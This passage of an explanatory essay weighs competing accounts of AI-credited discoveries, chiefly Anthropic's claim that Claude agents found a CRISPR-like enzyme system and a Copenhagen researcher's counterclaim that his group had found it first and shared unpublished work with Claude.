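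A wrong sign, like a gap, undercuts a proof without showing that the theorem is false. When a manuscript is withdrawn for either reason, a reader should go back to roughly what he thought of the theorem before the manuscript appeared.

OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland said that people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. His doubt is about how the model produced the proofs, which could all be correct even if OpenAI had given it far more help than it said.

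### Who found the enzymes?

The difference between a discovery and the account of how it was made caused more trouble in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had found the system with only high-level direction from its scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a known kind of enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. Nobody knows what the new system does, and other scientists had not yet reviewed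 the results.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. By his account in the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, he came across the enzymes in 2022 and hadn't yet published his findings. He said his group had used Claude for coding, drafting and administration, and had shared with it a draft of his dissertation, an unpublished manuscript and further details. The *New York Times* reviewed messages and other records that seem to confirm this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about the systems.

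An outsider should judge Anthropic's claims one at a time. The first is that these viruses contain the enzyme with the repeats and the protein beside it. Mestre's account supports this, because he says his own group had found the same arrangement. An outsider can therefore be more confident in this claim after the dispute than before.

Whether the finding was new depends on what Anthropic meant. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company acknowledged earlier work on the enzyme itself and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the protein. Mestre says his group had identified both more than a year earlier. If so, Claude was not the first, and his statement is a rebutting reason. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system. Both statements can be true, in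 which case the finding was new to the literature but not to the people who study these enzymes.

The hardest claim to judge is that Claude made the discovery on its own. Mestre fears Anthropic used his group's conversations to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. This denial deserves more weight than a vague one because it is specific, and an employee or a court could expose it if it were false. But Anthropic has a great deal to gain from the claim, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

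Mestre was struck by how similar the two sets of results were. Both groups had used the same 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA in an infected microbe. But even if Claude had worked independently, it would have been examining the same viruses and might well have found the same data and the same repeats, so the similarity is only modest evidence that it had help. Mestre also doubts that the agents could have found such rare enzymes so quickly, but they had the equivalent of nearly 20,000 hours of work by a single agent, which makes the speed less surprising. Records of what each agent searched for, and when, would be better evidence than the similarity or the speed.

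Without such records, an outsider should believe neither that Claude made the discovery unaided nor that it copied Mestre. Mestre concedes that the similarity could be a coincidence and says he can't be sure Anthropic relied on his work. He is nevertheless ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models. His decision is consistent with his doubt, because a scientist with unpublished results has a lot to lose if a company uses them, and he can protect himself by switching even if he thinks Anthropic is probably telling the truth.
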